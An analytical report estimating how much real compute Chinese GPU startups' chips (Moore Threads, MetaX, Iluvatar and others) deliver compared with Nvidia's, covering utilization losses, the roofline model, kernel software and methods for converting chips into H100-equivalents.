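In early 2025 Moore Threads announced that its S80 and S4000 could run a DeepSeek model with "excellent" performance. Tom's Hardware's *Moore Threads GPUs allegedly show 'excellent' inference performance with DeepSeek models* pointed out that the company gave no numbers or comparison with other hardware. The model had only 7 billion parameters and was distilled from the full DeepSeek R1, so running it was much easier than the later SiliconFlow test.

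FlagOS provides more detail for GLM-5.2, which its community adapted to the S5000, MetaX's C550 and two other Chinese chips. It publishes commands for starting the model on 16 S5000s and compares the answers with those from Nvidia hardware. On one reasoning test, the S5000 version scored 67.2 and the Nvidia version 69.2. These scores measure accuracy, and FlagOS does not report speed in tokens per second. The later white paper measured speed with the same card and model, though under favourable conditions.

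A small customer would need at least twice as many servers to run GLM-5.2 on S5000s as on H200s, whatever the speed of each card, because the S5000 has less memory. The model has 753 billion parameters, so its weights take up about 753 GB in FP8. Eight S5000s have 640 GB in total, so FlagOS splits the model between two servers. Eight H200s have 1,128 GB and could hold it in one.

### MetaX, Enflame and Biren

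There are fewer public inference results for the other three companies. For MetaX and Biren, the best evidence is still the C550's forward-pass test and the 2022 MLPerf entry described earlier, and neither helps much in judging decode speed.

The main evidence for Enflame's cards is Tencent's large orders. The orders show that a demanding buyer found a use for the cards, but they don't show how many tokens per second the cards process.

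Third-party inference engines could eventually provide better comparisons, because the same software could run on several makes of card. Qingcheng.AI, a Chinese startup that makes such an engine, has partnerships with Moore Threads, Enflame and Iluvatar, according to Fidelity's *Nvidia Faces New AI Challenge As Chinese Start-Up Unveils Framework*. The partnerships suggest that the companies are working on compatibility, but they don't show how fast the chips run.

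### Evidence from buyers

Iluvatar's revenue almost tripled to 945.7 million yuan in the first half of 2026, and the company made a profit (Peddie, *Iluvatar CoreX turns demand into profit*, 2026). Moore Threads' revenue rose 147% to 1.736 billion yuan over the same period (Global Times, *China's 'Nvidia alternative' Moore Threads posts 147.42% growth in H1 revenue*, 2026). Iluvatar says it has served more than 380 customers.

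Repeat orders would be stronger evidence of satisfaction, since returning buyers have already used the cards, but these totals do not separate repeat orders from first purchases. Iluvatar's growth also began well before the Tiangai 300. The company shipped 7,800 GPUs in 2022, 16,800 in 2024 and 15,700 in the first half of 2025, according to Barchart's *Iluvatar CoreX's Hong Kong IPO*, a promotional article.

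Customers may also buy for reasons other than speed. Beijing discourages Chinese companies from buying foreign chips, TecStudio noted, and American rules keep Nvidia's best ones out of China. Price matters too, since a slower card can be a sensible purchase if it is cheap enough. Iluvatar estimates that its IXL144 cabinet lowers the cost per million tokens by about 40% compared with an unnamed foreign system. If each card were only 5% faster than its rival, it would have to cost about 37% less to buy and run to produce that saving.

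The largest buyers, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, still prefer Nvidia's RTX PRO 5500 to Huawei's Ascend 950PR for inference, according to TecStudio. This isn't direct evidence about the five startups, but the three companies have the engineers to test both products thoroughly and could choose a Chinese chip if it served their models better. If a cloud company or telecom operator published curves like DeepSeek's for an S5000 or Tiangai 300 beside an H200, other buyers would learn far more than they can from order totals.

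## Where compute is lost between the peak figure and finished work

Nvidia's chips also deliver less than half their peak speed as finished work. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes training 6.9-billion-parameter language models on 128 H100s in enough detail to trace the loss in stages.

| Stage | TFLOPS per H100 | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|
| Dense 16-bit peak | 989 | 100% |
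| Fastest sustained matrix multiplication (estimate) | 794.5 | 80% |
| Arithmetic done in training | 558 | 56% |
| Useful arithmetic | about 400 | 41% |

The engineer Stas Bekman estimated the 794.5 figure. The 558 figure includes repeated work, because the runs used 8.32 operations per parameter per token instead of six, mainly to save memory. The last row excludes the extra operations.

All GPUs fall short of their peak, so a startup's chip is at a disadvantage only if it loses more than Nvidia's do. The S4000's overall loss seems ordinary by comparison. In *Moore Threads Launches MTT S4000 48 GB GPU for AI Training/Inference*, AleksandarK reports that a thousand-card cluster can train a 70-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens in 33 days, and a 130-billion-parameter model in 56 days. If both models used the same amount of text, each card did 29 to 32 useful TFLOPS, or about 30%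 of a 100 TFLOPS peak, which is within the range that the Lenovo researchers assume for the A100's generation. The training times come from the vendor and may be projections, but they suggest that the S4000 is slow mainly because its peak is low.

The losses overlap. For example, a speed measured under a power limit already reflects the lower clock, so multiplying all the losses together would count some of them twice.

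### Clock speed under a power limit

A peak figure assumes a fixed clock speed. The web page *peak FLOPS* derives the H100's 989 TFLOPS from 528 matrix units, each doing 1,024 operations per clock cycle, at 1.83 GHz. A chip under full load may not hold that speed. A faster clock needs a higher voltage, and energy per operation rises with the square of the voltage. When the card reaches its power limit, its firmware lowers the clock speed and voltage.

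*Joule is FLOP* (Liu, Mo and colleagues, 2026) reports that in large matrix multiplications on Nvidia's B200 (limited to about 1,000 watts) and H100 NVL (400 watts), the matrix units are busy for about 95% of clock cycles, but the chips run fewer cycles per second than the data sheet assumes. For the A100, Nvidia has calculated the peak in a supercomputer benchmark from a sustained clock of 1,305 MHz, rather than the chip's maximum of 1,410 MHz. At the lower clock, the A100's 16-bit peak would fall 7%, from 312 to about 289 TFLOPS.

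MetaX sells the C500 in two versions with different power limits. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026), by Li, Liu and colleagues, whose company operates C500 servers, lists 240 TFLOPS at 350 watts for the plug-in card and 280 TFLOPS at 450 watts for the module. The module's peak is 17% higher for 29% more power. The listing also supports the 240 TFLOPS figure rather than the 128 TFLOPS in EvoKernel's database.

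It is unclear whether the startups' chips slow down more than Nvidia's under load, because sustained clock speeds for them are hard to find. Less efficient manufacturing doesn't necessarily widen the gap between peak and sustained speed, because a vendor can advertise a clock speed low enough for the card to sustain. The inefficiency then appears as low peak performance per watt, as with the S4000.

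Software can recover a little of this loss by moving less data. In one large multiplication on the B200, data movement used 17.9% of the energy even though it caused no waiting. Liu and colleagues wrote a routine that needed 0.6% more cycles than the best one in Nvidia's library but used 5.6% less energy. The energy saving let the clock run faster, so the job finished 5.2% sooner. Across 60 matrix shapes from Qwen3 models, the average gain was 4.9% on the B200 and 6.6% on the H100 NVL.

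### Matrix multiplication in ideal conditions

Even large matrix multiplications, the work that suits a GPU best, run below peak. One reason is that the software cuts the result into tiles and gives each tile to a processor block. An H100 has 132 blocks. If a job has 140 tiles of equal size, the chip handles 132 in the first round and eight in the second, so it uses 53% of its capacity over the two rounds. Larger jobs that take many rounds waste a much smaller share of capacity.

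AMD publishes a figure for its own chips called "max-achievable FLOPS", the fastest sustained result its engineers measure across a range of matrix sizes. *Posts by Evan Masters* explains that in October 2026 AMD added "typical attained FLOPS", an average over a set of multiplications chosen before the test. Fixing the set in advance prevents a vendor from reporting only the sizes that suit its chip. The same two figures for an S5000 or a Tiangai 300 would be more useful than another peak figure.

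In the *SpikingBrain* forward-pass test, MetaX's C550 and the A100 reached nearly the same share of their peaks. This is indirect evidence, but the C550 doesn't appear to lose more compute than the A100 in work that is mostly matrix multiplication.

### Memory bandwidth and the roofline model

A chip also has to fetch the numbers it multiplies. The roofline model combines its arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth in one formula, given here as in AMD's *Hierarchical Roofline* (2022):

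attainable speed = the lower of (peak FLOPS) and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

A job's operations per byte is the amount of arithmetic it does for each byte it moves to or from memory. Attainable speed rises linearly with operations per byte until it reaches the chip's peak, then stays flat. It reaches the peak at the chip's balance point, which is its peak speed divided by its memory bandwidth. A job with fewer operations per byte than this leaves arithmetic units idle.

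The S4000's bandwidth is 768 gigabytes per second. Wccftech's *Moore Threads Unveils MTT S4000 GPU* and TweakTown's *Moore Threads MTT S4000 48GB AI GPU* both list its peak as 100 TFLOPS at FP16 and 200 TOPS at INT8. At 100 TFLOPS, its balance point is about 130 operations per byte, compared with 156 for the A100, so the S4000 has slightly more bandwidth for its arithmetic speed. AleksandarK lists 200 for both formats, which would put the balance point at about 260, but the FP16 figure is probably a slip.

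Generating text for a single user is an extreme case of work limited by memory bandwidth. For each token, the chip reads every parameter once and does two operations with it. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 GB in FP16, so the S4000, with a bandwidth of 768 GB/s, can read it at most about 55 times per second. At 55 tokens per second, the card does 0.77 TFLOPS of useful work, which is 0.8% of its peak if the peak is 100 TFLOPS, or 0.4% if it is 200.

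The table repeats the calculation for other chips. It uses the earlier estimate of 500 TFLOPS for the S5000 and Li and colleagues' figures for the C500, including a bandwidth of 1.84 terabytes per second.

| Chip | 16-bit peak (TFLOPS) | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Balance point (operations per byte) | 7B model, one user (tokens/s, at most) | Share of peak used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4000 | 100 | 0.77 | 130 | 55 | 0.8% |
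| C500 | 240 | 1.84 | 130 | 131 | 0.8% |
| S5000 | about 500 | 1.6 | about 310 | 114 | 0.3% |
| A100 | 312 | 2.0 | 156 | 143 | 0.6% |
| H20 | 148 | 4.0 | 37 | 286 | 2.7% |
| H100 | 989 | 3.35 | 295 | 239 | 0.3% |
| H200 | 989 | 4.8 | 206 | 343 | 0.5% |

The startups' chips have no less bandwidth relative to their peaks than Nvidia's. The S4000 and C500 have lower balance points than the A100, and the S5000's is close to the H100's. But although the S5000's 16-bit peak is 1.6 times the A100's, its maximum writing speed is lower.

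Some other work depends much less on bandwidth. With a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the chip uses each parameter 1,000 times per read, or about 1,000 operations per byte, so arithmetic speed sets the limit. Multiplying two square matrices with *n* rows in a 16-bit format takes about *n* ÷ 3 operations per byte. An S4000 can approach its peak once the matrices have about 390 rows, while an S5000 needs about 940. Simple steps such as adding two lists of numbers do less than one operation per byte, so bandwidth limits them on every chip in the table.

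Advertised memory bandwidth is also a theoretical maximum. *Beneath the Tokens* (2026) reports that a routine for generating text on an Nvidia GPU reached 579 GB/s, about 97% of the maximum. *From Roofline to Ruggedness* (2026) describes a card with GDDR6 memory that reached about 270 of its advertised 456 GB/s. Using the measured bandwidth in the formula instead of the advertised one raised the share of the paper's test cases classified as limited by memory from 45% to 68%.

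The S4000 also has GDDR6 memory, according to Tom's Hardware, but the memory type alone doesn't explain the 59% result, so the S4000 may reach a different share of its advertised bandwidth. The GPU in *Beneath the Tokens* was probably Nvidia's A10, which also uses GDDR6 and has 600 GB/s of bandwidth. If the S4000 did reach only 59%, its limit for one user would fall from 55 tokens per second to about 32. A direct test of an S4000 would measure its actual bandwidth in minutes.

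### Why a high utilization can mean a slow chip

The roofline model also explains why a high MFU does not prove that a chip is fast. On a job that does 100 operations per byte, four chips rank in opposite order by utilization and by speed. The H20 can run it at 148 TFLOPS, its full peak. The C500 can reach at most 184 TFLOPS (77% of its peak), the A100 200 TFLOPS (64%) and the H100 335 TFLOPS (34%).

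A chip with a modest peak and ample bandwidth is a sensible design for jobs with few operations per byte. It costs less than a chip with more arithmetic units, which would sit idle on such jobs. High utilization may therefore indicate good value, but not high speed.

Moore Threads used this difference between chips in a demonstration in July 2026. *直击WAIC2026｜摩尔线程展示不同GPU异构协同效果* (李, 2026) reported that three S5000 servers and two "Hxx" servers together matched about nine Hxx servers. The company split prefill from decode, presumably giving prefill to the S5000s, as in its later white paper. If the two Hxx servers handled the same decode load as before, the three S5000 servers replaced seven Hxx servers at prefill, or about 2.3 each.

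The Hxx is probably the H20. An S5000 has only about half the peak of an H100 or H200, so it could hardly be 2.3 times as fast as either at work limited by arithmetic. Its peak is 3.4 times the H20's, so by this rough calculation the speedup in the demonstration was about 70% of what the peak figures imply. The vendor chose the task and the setup, and a task with more decode would have favoured the H20.

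### Memory capacity

A chip can serve many users at once by reading each parameter once and using it for all of them. With *n* users, it does about *n* operations for each byte of parameters, so an S4000 would need around 130 users to approach its peak. But each user also needs memory for a KV cache, which holds intermediate results from the earlier text. A model built like Llama2-7B stores about half a megabyte per token, or roughly 1 GB for a 2,000-token conversation.

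After loading the model, a 48 GB S4000 has room for about 32 such conversations and an 80 GB A100 for about 63. Reading all that memory for every token would limit the S4000 to about 515 tokens per second in total and the A100 to about 1,580. The A100's advantage therefore grows from 2.6 times with one user to 3.1 times with full memory. Newer models have smaller caches, which makes this increase smaller.

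In the Shanghai laboratory's test, a shortage of memory held back training on the anonymous Chip D, which has 32 GB. Nvidia's larger chips can also run short. O'Brien and colleagues recomputed results to save memory on 80 GB H100s, even for a 6.9-billion-parameter model. The extra loss on Chinese hardware is large at 32 GB, moderate for the S4000 (48 GB) and the C500 (64 GB), and probably absent for the Tiangai 300 (144 GB) compared with an H200.

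### Links between chips

The same reasoning applies to the links between cards. Li and colleagues divide peak speed by communication bandwidth to find how many operations a job must do per byte exchanged for the links not to limit its speed. Moore Threads lists 240 GB/s of link bandwidth for the S4000, which puts this threshold at about 420 operations per byte. The threshold is 520 for the A100, with 600 GB/s, and about 1,100 for the H100, with 900 GB/s. The S4000's links are slower than the H100's, but its arithmetic is slower by a larger factor, so it should lose a smaller share of its speed to communication, provided the vendors count bandwidth in the same way.

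Exchanges between chips also involve delays that bandwidth figures leave out. In tests on eight H100s, Li and colleagues measured a communication efficiency of 87% for 64-megabyte messages and 93% for 2-gigabyte ones, because a larger message spreads the fixed delay over more data. Small messages are common when a model generates text. If a model has 80 layers, each with two exchanges that take 20 microseconds each, the exchanges alone take 3.2 milliseconds per token and limit each user to about 310 tokens per second, however fast the chips are. For text generation, the startups' link delays would be more informative than their bandwidths.

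The S4000's direct links join at most eight cards, so larger clusters also need a network. TechNode's *Moore Threads packs 256 GPUs into its MTT C256 system* (2026) describes a newer system whose fast links connect 256 GPUs as a single unit. This should help with MoE models, whose experts exchange data across many cards, but it doesn't help S4000s already in use.

Slower chips also lose compute indirectly, because a customer needs more of them for the same job. If 3,000 cards have to do the work of 1,000 A100s, more cards take part in each exchange, and there is a greater chance that one slow card will delay the rest.

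### Missing and slow kernels

A kernel is a small program that runs one operation on the GPU, such as a matrix multiplication or a step of attention. Nvidia and its users have written and tuned kernels for many years. When a startup's library lacks a kernel, a developer has to write it, and a poor version can waste most of the chip's speed. MetaX's slow linear attention, described earlier, is one example.

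How much a slow kernel delays a job depends on the share of the job's time its operation normally takes. If that share is 10%, running the operation at half speed makes the whole job 10% longer, and running it at a fifth of normal speed makes the job 40% longer.

*KernelGenBench*, by Zang, Tao and colleagues (2026), provides the most detailed recent evidence on the startups' kernel software. They asked AI systems to write 110 standard operations in the cross-platform language Triton and ran the results on six platforms, including Nvidia's A100, Moore Threads' S5000 and Iluvatar's BI-V150, an older card than the Tiangai 300. A kernel passed only if it gave correct answers for every tested combination of shape and number format.

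The speeds below are relative to PyTorch's existing kernels on the same chip. A score of 1.09 on the S5000 therefore means 9% faster than PyTorch's kernels on that chip, and it doesn't compare the S5000 with an A100.

| AI system | A100: passed, speed | S5000: passed, speed | BI-V150: passed, speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 92%, 0.86 | 93%, 0.80 | 83%, 0.83 |
| AKO4all (Opus 4.6) | 91%, 1.00 | 88%, 1.09 | 80%, 1.07 |
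| AutoKernel (GLM-5.0) | 87%, 1.00 | 56%, 1.01 | 25%, 1.01 |

With the strongest model, Moore Threads' platform was almost as easy to program as Nvidia's, while Iluvatar's was somewhat harder. With AutoKernel and a weaker model, the pass rate on Iluvatar's card fell sharply. Most systems had one attempt at each task, so small differences mean little.

In 288 records, the S5000's software rejected code that mixed 32-bit and 64-bit integers. On the BI-V150, missing functions, language features or number formats affected at least 10 of the 110 operations, and the compiler sometimes hung or crashed. Zang and colleagues also counted an operation as failed if the platform had no built-in version to compare it with, so a low pass rate may partly reflect gaps in the vendor's library.

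The startups' existing kernels may have more room for improvement than Nvidia's. AKO4all only matched Nvidia's kernels but beat Moore Threads' by 9% and Iluvatar's by 7%. However, the set of successful operations differed between platforms, and these gaps are small compared with the differences in peak speed. The test also left out the most heavily tuned routines. In a separate test on the A100, AI-written replacements for Nvidia's cuBLAS library typically ran at about half the library's speed. A startup without an equally good library could lose as much speed, but Zang and colleagues do not report an equivalent test on the startups' chips.

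Porting takes extra effort even when the code eventually works. On the same tasks, the same AI system used 1.27 to 2.06 times as many tokens on the five non-Nvidia platforms as on the A100 and took 1.67 to 2 times as long. On one anonymous platform, the finished kernels ran at only 0.18 times the speed of the platform's own. FlagOS's *KernelGenBench* repository lists MetaX and Huawei's Ascend alongside the four named platforms, so these two are probably the anonymous ones, but the results do not show which is which.

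The testers had some stake in the outcome. Most work at BAAI, which promotes software for Chinese chips, and they thank the vendors for technical feedback and support. Iluvatar's low scores make it less likely that the testers skewed the results to please vendors.

AI could make missing kernels a temporary problem. *Kernel-Smith* (2026) describes two models trained to convert Nvidia code into fast code for MetaX's software. The smaller, with 30 billion parameters, outperformed much larger general models on the study's speed measure. But *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) tested several models on changes taken from real AI software projects and found that they could not reliably produce correct, fast kernels. Stronger models have come out since these tests, so a vendor can probably automate more now than the results suggest.

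Software losses also affected AMD, which had far more engineers and experience than any of the five Chinese startups. Patel, Nishball and Knuhtsen (2024) tested AMD's MI300X for five months. Its specifications were much better on paper than those of Nvidia's H100 and H200, but they concluded that those specifications did not represent its real performance.

### Failures and restarts

When a card fails during training, the whole job usually stops. The operators lose the work since the last saved copy, plus the time needed to restart. On average a failure comes halfway between two saves, so

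share of time lost ≈ (half the interval between saves + restart time) ÷ average time between failures

If a cluster saves its progress every 30 minutes, takes 15 minutes to restart and fails every eight hours, it loses about 6% of its time. With twice as many cards of the same reliability, it fails every four hours and the loss doubles to 12.5%. Slower chips can therefore lose more time to failures than H100s, even if each card is just as reliable, because the same job needs more of them.

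There is little evidence on how often the startups' hardware fails. Moore Threads and *SpikingBrain* reported uninterrupted runs, which look better than Reflection's experience with Nvidia's B300s, but the comparison proves little because Reflection published its failures and had a much larger cluster.

*On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) describes running two large models on a server with 16 Ascend 910 chips, which are made by Huawei rather than a startup. The vendor's software needed 12 corrections before both models worked properly. Yu also had to switch off several features meant to increase speed because they caused errors or crashes. Under sustained load, faults in the chips' cores sometimes crashed the program, and a monitoring script had to restart it.

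Yu's account covers a single server and has no matching Nvidia test, so it cannot show how much worse Ascend is. But Yu considers Huawei's software among the most mature alternatives to Nvidia's, and the startups have had fewer large customers who could expose such faults. The startups' chips may avoid some of the problems because their design is closer to Nvidia's.

### Which losses software can reduce after sale

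| Loss | Fixed in the hardware | What software can change | Worse than on Nvidia's chips? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock under a power limit | Energy per operation, cooling | Unnecessary data movement | Unknown |
| Matrix multiplication | Arithmetic units | Tile sizes and scheduling | Not on the C550, by indirect evidence |
| Memory bandwidth | Bytes per second | Bytes the job needs | Not in proportion to peak |
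| Memory capacity | Gigabytes per card | Recomputation and division of the model | Yes on cards with little memory |
| Links | Bandwidth, minimum delay | Overlap with arithmetic | Not on paper for the S4000 |
| Kernels | Supported number formats | Nearly everything else | Yes, by an amount that varies with the operation |
| Failures | Defective or fragile parts | Bugs, saving and restarting | Unknown |

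Software can work within a chip's fixed memory bandwidth by moving less data. Storing a model's parameters in 8 bits instead of 16 would raise the S4000's limit for one user from 55 to about 110 tokens per second. Combining several operations into one kernel also reduces data movement. Three simple operations run separately each read and write every 16-bit value, moving 12 bytes per value in total, while a single kernel that does all three moves only 4.

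Some improvements need hardware support. Moore Threads added FP8 arithmetic only in its fourth chip generation, so no software update will give the third-generation S4000 the FP8 speedup that the company advertises for the S5000. The lack of hardware support was more expensive for Enflame, which wrote down its second-generation chips in 2023.

Kernels offer the most room for improvement, but a particular customer may never benefit. As with graphics drivers, engineers tune the most popular workloads first, and they have less reason to work on an old card once its successor is on sale.

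## How to discount Chinese GPUs when estimating AI capacity

Most of the losses described above also affect Nvidia's chips, so an analyst converting Chinese chips into Nvidia-equivalents should deduct only the extra loss on the Chinese chips. Most published estimates compare peak figures with no deduction, only a caveat that real performance may differ.

### Four conversion methods

The usual method compares peak speeds. In its database *AI chip sales*, Epoch AI divides a chip's peak speed for dense 8-bit operations by the H100's, then multiplies the ratio by the number of chips to get H100-equivalents (H100e). An A100 counts as 0.32 H100e.

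A second method uses total processing performance (TPP), which the American export rules define as peak speed multiplied by the number of bits in the format. The H100's TPP is about 15,800 at both 16 bits (989 × 16) and 8 bits (1,979 × 8), so a vendor gains nothing by quoting the shorter format. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, uses TPP to compare Huawei with Nvidia.

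TPP is still unreliable if the vendor doesn't disclose the precision behind its TFLOPS figure. Moore Threads advertises 1,000 TFLOPS for its S5000. If that figure is for FP8, the card's TPP is 8,000, about half that of an H100. An analyst who assumed it was a 16-bit figure would calculate a TPP of 16,000 and count each card as a full H100.

The peak itself can also differ between sources. For the Siyuan 590, made by the larger Chinese company Cambricon, Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists 512 TOPS in INT8, 345 TFLOPS in FP16 and a TPP of 4,493. The chip counts as 0.26, 0.35 or 0.28 H100e, depending on which figure the analyst uses.

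Peak arithmetic speed is a particularly poor measure of chips suited to inference. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* converts China's roughly 1.5 million H20s into 224,000 H100 equivalents, or 0.15 each, but says the H20 may be better than the H100 at serving models. Comparing memory bandwidth instead makes each H20 worth 1.19 H100s, about eight times as much.

The choice of metric also changes how far Huawei's estimated output trails Nvidia's. In *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?*, updated in September 2026, Epoch AI estimates what Huawei could make this year with only Chinese-made memory. Nvidia's output is nearly 200 times that amount by TPP and 71 times by bandwidth.

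The fourth method compares throughput on a real job, so it reflects software as well as hardware. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, publishes such measurements in its InferenceX benchmark, which SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* describes as independent and vendor-neutral. But a throughput ratio applies only to the model and software tested. Epoch AI notes that the choice of inference framework alone can change speed more than tenfold on the same hardware.

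Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, estimates delivered throughput for Huawei's chips from an engineering model, not from tests. One Nvidia GB300 has about twice the memory capacity and bandwidth of an Ascend 950DT, and Cunningham estimates that it does the inference work of three to five Ascends and the training work of eight to ten. One inference comparison uses a measured InferenceX figure for Nvidia but a modelled one for Huawei.

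The training ratio may overstate Nvidia's advantage. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 Ascend 950DTs would need 49 days for a job of 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, while the same number of GB300s could in theory finish in about five. Those times imply that the Ascends would run at 11% of their FP8 peak and the GB300s at more than 20%. Reflection's B300s averaged about 14% of their 16-bit peak over Beam's pretraining, or 7% of their FP8 peak. Reflection trained Beam mostly in BF16, and an FP8 run would have reached a higher share of the FP8 peak, but probably not three times as high.

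| Estimate | Conversion | Adjusts for software or utilization | Counts the five startups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, chip sales | Peak 8-bit speed | No | No, as of July 2026 |
| Epoch AI, Huawei report | TPP and, separately, bandwidth | No | No |
| McGuire | Advertised TPP | No | No |
| ChinaTalk | Peak 8-bit speed | No | Yes |
| Cunningham | Modelled throughput | Yes | Mentions them without converting |

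The choice of number format alone can more than double an estimate of the gap between American and Chinese AI capacity. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that, without exports or smuggling, the United States would gain 21 to 49 times as much AI compute as China from chips made in 2026. The figure depends on whether the calculation uses the FP4 or FP8 speed of Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

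Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which its *AI chips* page dates to 9 November 2026, accounts for memory and links between chips as well as arithmetic. By this index, the capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold.

### Published estimates of China's total

ChinaTalk estimates that China has access to 2.8 million H100e of compute, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. About 1.0 million of this is in data centres abroad that Chinese companies use remotely. Chinese-designed chips supply 904,000 H100e. The five startups together account for about 36,700, which is 4% of the Chinese-designed compute and 1.3% of the total.

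An official Chinese figure provides a rough check on ChinaTalk's estimate. A ChinaTalk reader pointed out a government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaFLOPS at the end of 2025. If that is a 16-bit figure, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, not far from ChinaTalk's 1.8 million for chips inside China. However, the official count may leave out smuggled chips, which make up a quarter of ChinaTalk's figure.

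Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that about 10% of the world's AI compute since 2022, including Chinese-made chips, has ended up in China. Federal Reserve staff (2026) use Epoch AI's data on computing clusters and treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds because they cover only verified systems.

Estimates for single sites also use peak figures. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that one Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has a capacity of 81,000 H100e, based on satellite images, a model of the cooling equipment, and the efficiency of the chips the site probably holds. Satellite images can help estimate how much power a site could use, but they don't show how much useful work its chips do.

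For Huawei, disagreement over the number of chips matters more than any plausible software discount. The US Commerce Department said in June 2025 that China would make 200,000 AI chips that year. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei alone made 800,000, and suggests the department may have counted only chips produced entirely within China. Huawei also used foreign memory and processor dies made in Taiwan.

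McGuire provides one of the few figures for the software discount, from DeepSeek researchers who found that Huawei's Ascend 910C performs 60% as well as an Nvidia chip despite having 80% of its TPP. Dividing 60 by 80 gives 0.75, so a count of 910Cs based on peak performance needs to be reduced by a further quarter. McGuire identifies the Nvidia chip as the H100 in one place and the H200 in another, which have the same peak arithmetic speed but different memory.

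Applying that factor would remove about 175,000 H100e if applied to all the Huawei chips in ChinaTalk's estimate, and about 9,000 if applied to the five startups' chips. ChinaTalk's estimate for smuggled chips alone ranges from 193,500 to 1.3 million H100e. Discounting the startups' chips therefore makes little difference to China's total, but it matters a great deal for judging what the startups contribute or what a particular cluster can do.

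### A formula for usable capacity

The terms from the earlier sections combine into one formula for training:

usable capacity = chips installed × share in use × peak FLOPS per chip × MFU × effective training time

The result is useful operations per second, averaged over the period. The peak must be the one the tester used to calculate the MFU. If the published MFU already includes time lost to restarts, multiplying by effective training time would count that loss twice.

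Meituan's LongCat 2.0 shows how MFU and effective training time combine. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained this MoE model on more than 50,000 domestic accelerators, which Cunningham believes were probably Huawei 910Bs or similar chips. Cunningham estimates that training took 10²⁵ operations and 1.7 million chip-days, or about 68 useful TFLOPS per chip. A 910B with a peak of 320 TFLOPS would deliver 96 TFLOPS at Cunningham's assumed 30% MFU. An average of 68 would then require effective training time of about 71%, near the top of Cunningham's range of 40 to 75%.

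To find Nvidia-equivalents, an analyst works out the same product for one Nvidia chip and divides by it. Any loss that both chips suffer equally cancels out:

Nvidia-equivalents = chips × (peak ratio) × (MFU ratio) × (ratio of effective training time)

Each ratio is the Chinese chip's value divided by the Nvidia chip's. This version assumes that both stocks have the same share in use.

### Converting 10,000 MetaX C550s

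The C550's implied peak is 280 TFLOPS and the A800's is 312, so 10,000 C550s have about the same peak performance as 9,000 A800s. In the *SpikingBrain* training test, the C550 reached an MFU of 23.4% and the A800 reached 25.8%. Adjusting for this difference by multiplying 9,000 by 23.4 ÷ 25.8 lowers the estimate to about 8,100 A800s.

The most common mistake is to multiply the 9,000 by the C550's own 23.4%, which gives 2,100. That many A800s would match the C550s' work only if they ran at 100% of their peak, which no A800 does. At 25.8% of peak, they would do only about a quarter of that work.

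The C550's own MFU does belong in an estimate of how long a job will take. Ten thousand C550s at 23.4% MFU do about 0.66 × 10¹⁸ useful operations per second. At that rate, the 1.73 × 10²⁴ operations needed to train Qwen3-8B would take 31 days. If only 60% of the cards were available and effective training time were 80%, the job would take 64 days.

The figure of 8,100 could be as low as 6,000 or as high as 8,800 with the other parameter count and the higher A800 utilization considered earlier.

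A fair comparison also requires both chips to run the same model. Dividing the C550's 65 useful TFLOPS by the 380 to 430 that Meta got from each H100 would make 10,000 C550s worth 1,500 to 1,700 H100s, compared with 2,800 by peak TFLOPS. But Meta was training an ordinary Llama model, while the C550 was running the *SpikingBrain* model, whose unusual layers slowed it.

### When the discount is large

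Chip D, the anonymous 32 GB chip in the Shanghai laboratory's tests, needs a much larger discount. Its peak is 1.5 to 2 times the A100's, but it reached only about 60 useful TFLOPS when training a model with 100 billion parameters. The laboratory did not run that test on an A100. If an A100 reached 40 to 50% MFU on the same model, it would deliver 125 to 156 useful TFLOPS, and Chip D would be worth 0.4 to 0.5 of an A100. Counting it by peak performance would then overstate its capacity by a factor of three to five.

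An MFU of 40 to 50% is a reasonable assumption for a well-tuned A100, because an Nvidia chip reached 56.4% on a similar model in the *HETHUB* tests. The earlier estimate of 0.55 to 0.77 is based on a more cautious MFU of 25 to 35%.

In the same tests, Chip A needs almost no discount beyond its lower peak. Its peak is 0.58 of the A100's, and its 82 useful TFLOPS are 0.53 to 0.66 of what an A100 would deliver at 40 to 50% MFU. Chip A also has 96 GB of memory, three times as much as Chip D. Applying the same discount to all Chinese chips would be badly wrong for Chip A, Chip D, or both.

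### Suggested ranges

The factors below are judgments based on a few tests. Each applies to the ratio of the Chinese chip's specification to the Nvidia chip's.

| Work | Starting ratio | Multiply by |
|---|---|---|
| Training, 64 GB or more per card | 16-bit peak | 0.6–0.9 |
| Training a large model, 32 GB per card | 16-bit peak | 0.2–0.5 |
| Prefill | Peak in the format used | 0.7–1.0 |
| Decode | Memory bandwidth | 0.6–0.9 |

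The top of the first training range comes from the C550's result against the A800. If the A800 had reached 35% MFU, the factor would have been 0.67. DeepSeek's experience with the 910C gives a factor of 0.75. The range for 32 GB cards comes from Chip D and should not apply to small models, which need far less memory.

Prefill needs a smaller discount because it consists mostly of large matrix multiplications, which vendors tune first. In the forward-pass test, the C550's utilization of its peak performance was about 80 to 100% of the A100's. The relative figure for Biren's BR104 was 77 to 96% in the MLPerf tests, whose workload resembles prefill. Moore Threads' demonstration with the probable H20s implies about 70%.

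The decode range has the weakest support because none of the five companies has published a decode comparison with a named Nvidia chip that includes the test conditions needed to interpret it. Huawei's Ascend 950DT has half the B200's bandwidth, and in DeepSeek's speed curves it reached 36% of the B200's throughput under heavy load, or 32% at equal speed per user. Dividing those throughput ratios by the bandwidth ratio gives a factor of 0.64 to 0.72. Cunningham's model comparing the same chip with the GB300 gives 0.61 to 0.69. The upper end of the decode range allows for a startup whose software gap is as small as the C550's in training.

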